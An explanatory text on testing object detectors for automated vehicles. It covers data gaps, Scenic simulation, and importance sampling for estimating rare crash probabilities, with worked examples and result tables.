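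Weighting also can't help with a condition that the data don't contain. If a condition occurs in one of 1,000 drives, a test set of 500 randomly chosen drives has a 61% chance of missing it. The set would need 2,995 drives to have a 95% chance of including the condition at least once, and one drive with the condition is far too little data for a test.

Engineers sometimes remove conditions deliberately. The adverse-weather dataset leaves out manoeuvres such as starting up and final parking because they lie outside the intended route. That is reasonable for a vehicle tested on this route, but anyone who reused the data for another vehicle could not use it to find a weakness in car parks. An expert or a language model can suggest a condition that is missing from the data, but someone then has to record or simulate it.

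### Simulating rare conditions

Engineers can use a simulator to produce a rare condition as often as they like, and the simulator provides the exact position of every object. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) presents a programming language for this purpose. An engineer describes a kind of scene, such as one car partly hiding another at midnight in the rain, and the software generates random scenes that fit the description.

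Fremont and colleagues rendered their scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained a car detector on 4,000 general images and tested it on three sets of new ones.

| Test images | Share of detections that were correct | Share of cars found |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

The conclusion that the detector does worse on rainy nights holds for its false detections, but the share of cars it found fell by only 1.5 percentage points. If each test set had 500 cars, as the general one did, that drop is about one standard error.

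Simulation can also separate causes that occur together on real roads. In one image, the detector had mistaken a single car for three. Fremont and colleagues generated 150 variations at a time, changing some features and keeping the others fixed. 80.3% of detections were correct when they changed the car's model and colour, compared with 50.5% when they changed only the background, so the background was probably not the cause. Further variations also pointed to the car's closeness to the camera and its angle.

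The weak point is realism, because the detector may respond differently to rain in the game than to real rain on a real lens. Generating a million more images makes the estimate for the game's rain more precise but doesn't measure this difference. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that pictures from image generators may also differ from real ones in ways that bias the test. Researchers can check a simulator by comparing the detector's miss rates on simulated and real images in conditions common enough to measure both. If the rates agree, the results for rarer conditions are more credible, though not proven.

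In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) ran a detector on real images from KITTI and trained a small neural network on the results for 37,498 vehicles and other road users. Given an object's type, position, orientation and occlusion, the network predicts the probability that the detector will find it. In the simulator, the network replaces the camera and the detector, so the tests need no artificial images.

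One study simulated a car that follows another at 70 kilometres per hour and has to brake when the one in front stops. A crash happens only if the detector misses the car ahead many times in a row, and no crash occurred in 10,000 ordinary simulations. With $N$ simulations of an event with probability $\mu$, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$, so estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1% would take 10 billion simulations.

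Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. If a scenario has probability $p$ in reality and $q$ in the simulation, each failure in it counts as $p/q$ failures. Suppose a condition covers 0.1% of driving and the system fails 10% of the time there and never elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.0001, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain no failure. If half the simulations take place in the condition, about 50 of the 1,000 fail. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 failures, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.002/1000 = 0.0001$, which matches the true rate.

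In the braking scenario, Innes and Ramamoorthy let the program learn when to make the detector fail. After 10 rounds of 100 simulations, it lowered the detection probability mainly at distances where a miss would cause a crash. The table compares the final results with those of a cruder method, which gave the detector a 50% chance of missing the car at every step.

| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
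|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | not reported |
| 50% misses at every step | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% misses at every step | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned misses | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The crude method produced the most crashes, but they were so unlikely in real conditions that its estimate is useless. With 100 simulations, its standard error is less than a fifth of its estimate, yet the learned method's estimate is more than 10³² times as large. So a small standard error does not prove that importance sampling has found the most likely failures. Nobody can check the learned method's estimate directly, because it would take hundreds of trillions of ordinary simulations to produce even one crash.

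A more serious problem is that the simulation treats misses in successive frames as independent, given the position, occlusion and other recorded features. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate how rare failures can be with a detector that is right 99% of the time and causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle in 20 successive images. If the misses are independent, the probability is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. But suppose that after each miss, the chance of missing in the next image is 90%, perhaps because the sun is still shining into the camera. Then the probability is $0.01 \times 0.9^{19}$, or about one in 740.

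Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their network leaves out weather, time of day and reflections, which also affect detection. These factors persist from frame to frame, so the true crash probability could be far higher than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The network also can't represent false detections or any condition missing from the KITTI images.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, explains the same approach using a cruise control and a drone as examples. It recommends drawing some of the tests from ordinary operation, so that the result depends less on guessing correctly where failures lie. The approach gives an upper bound on the failure probability, which holds only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed frequencies of operating conditions are right. In the example above, if the condition made up 1% of driving instead of the assumed 0.1%,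 the true failure rate would be 10 times the estimate.

The same weighting works for real recordings. A team could send its test vehicles out mainly on rainy nights, then weight the results by how often such nights occur in operation. This avoids the realism problem and provides many separate drives in the condition. It is practical for rain and darkness, but much less so for conditions too rare or dangerous to seek out.
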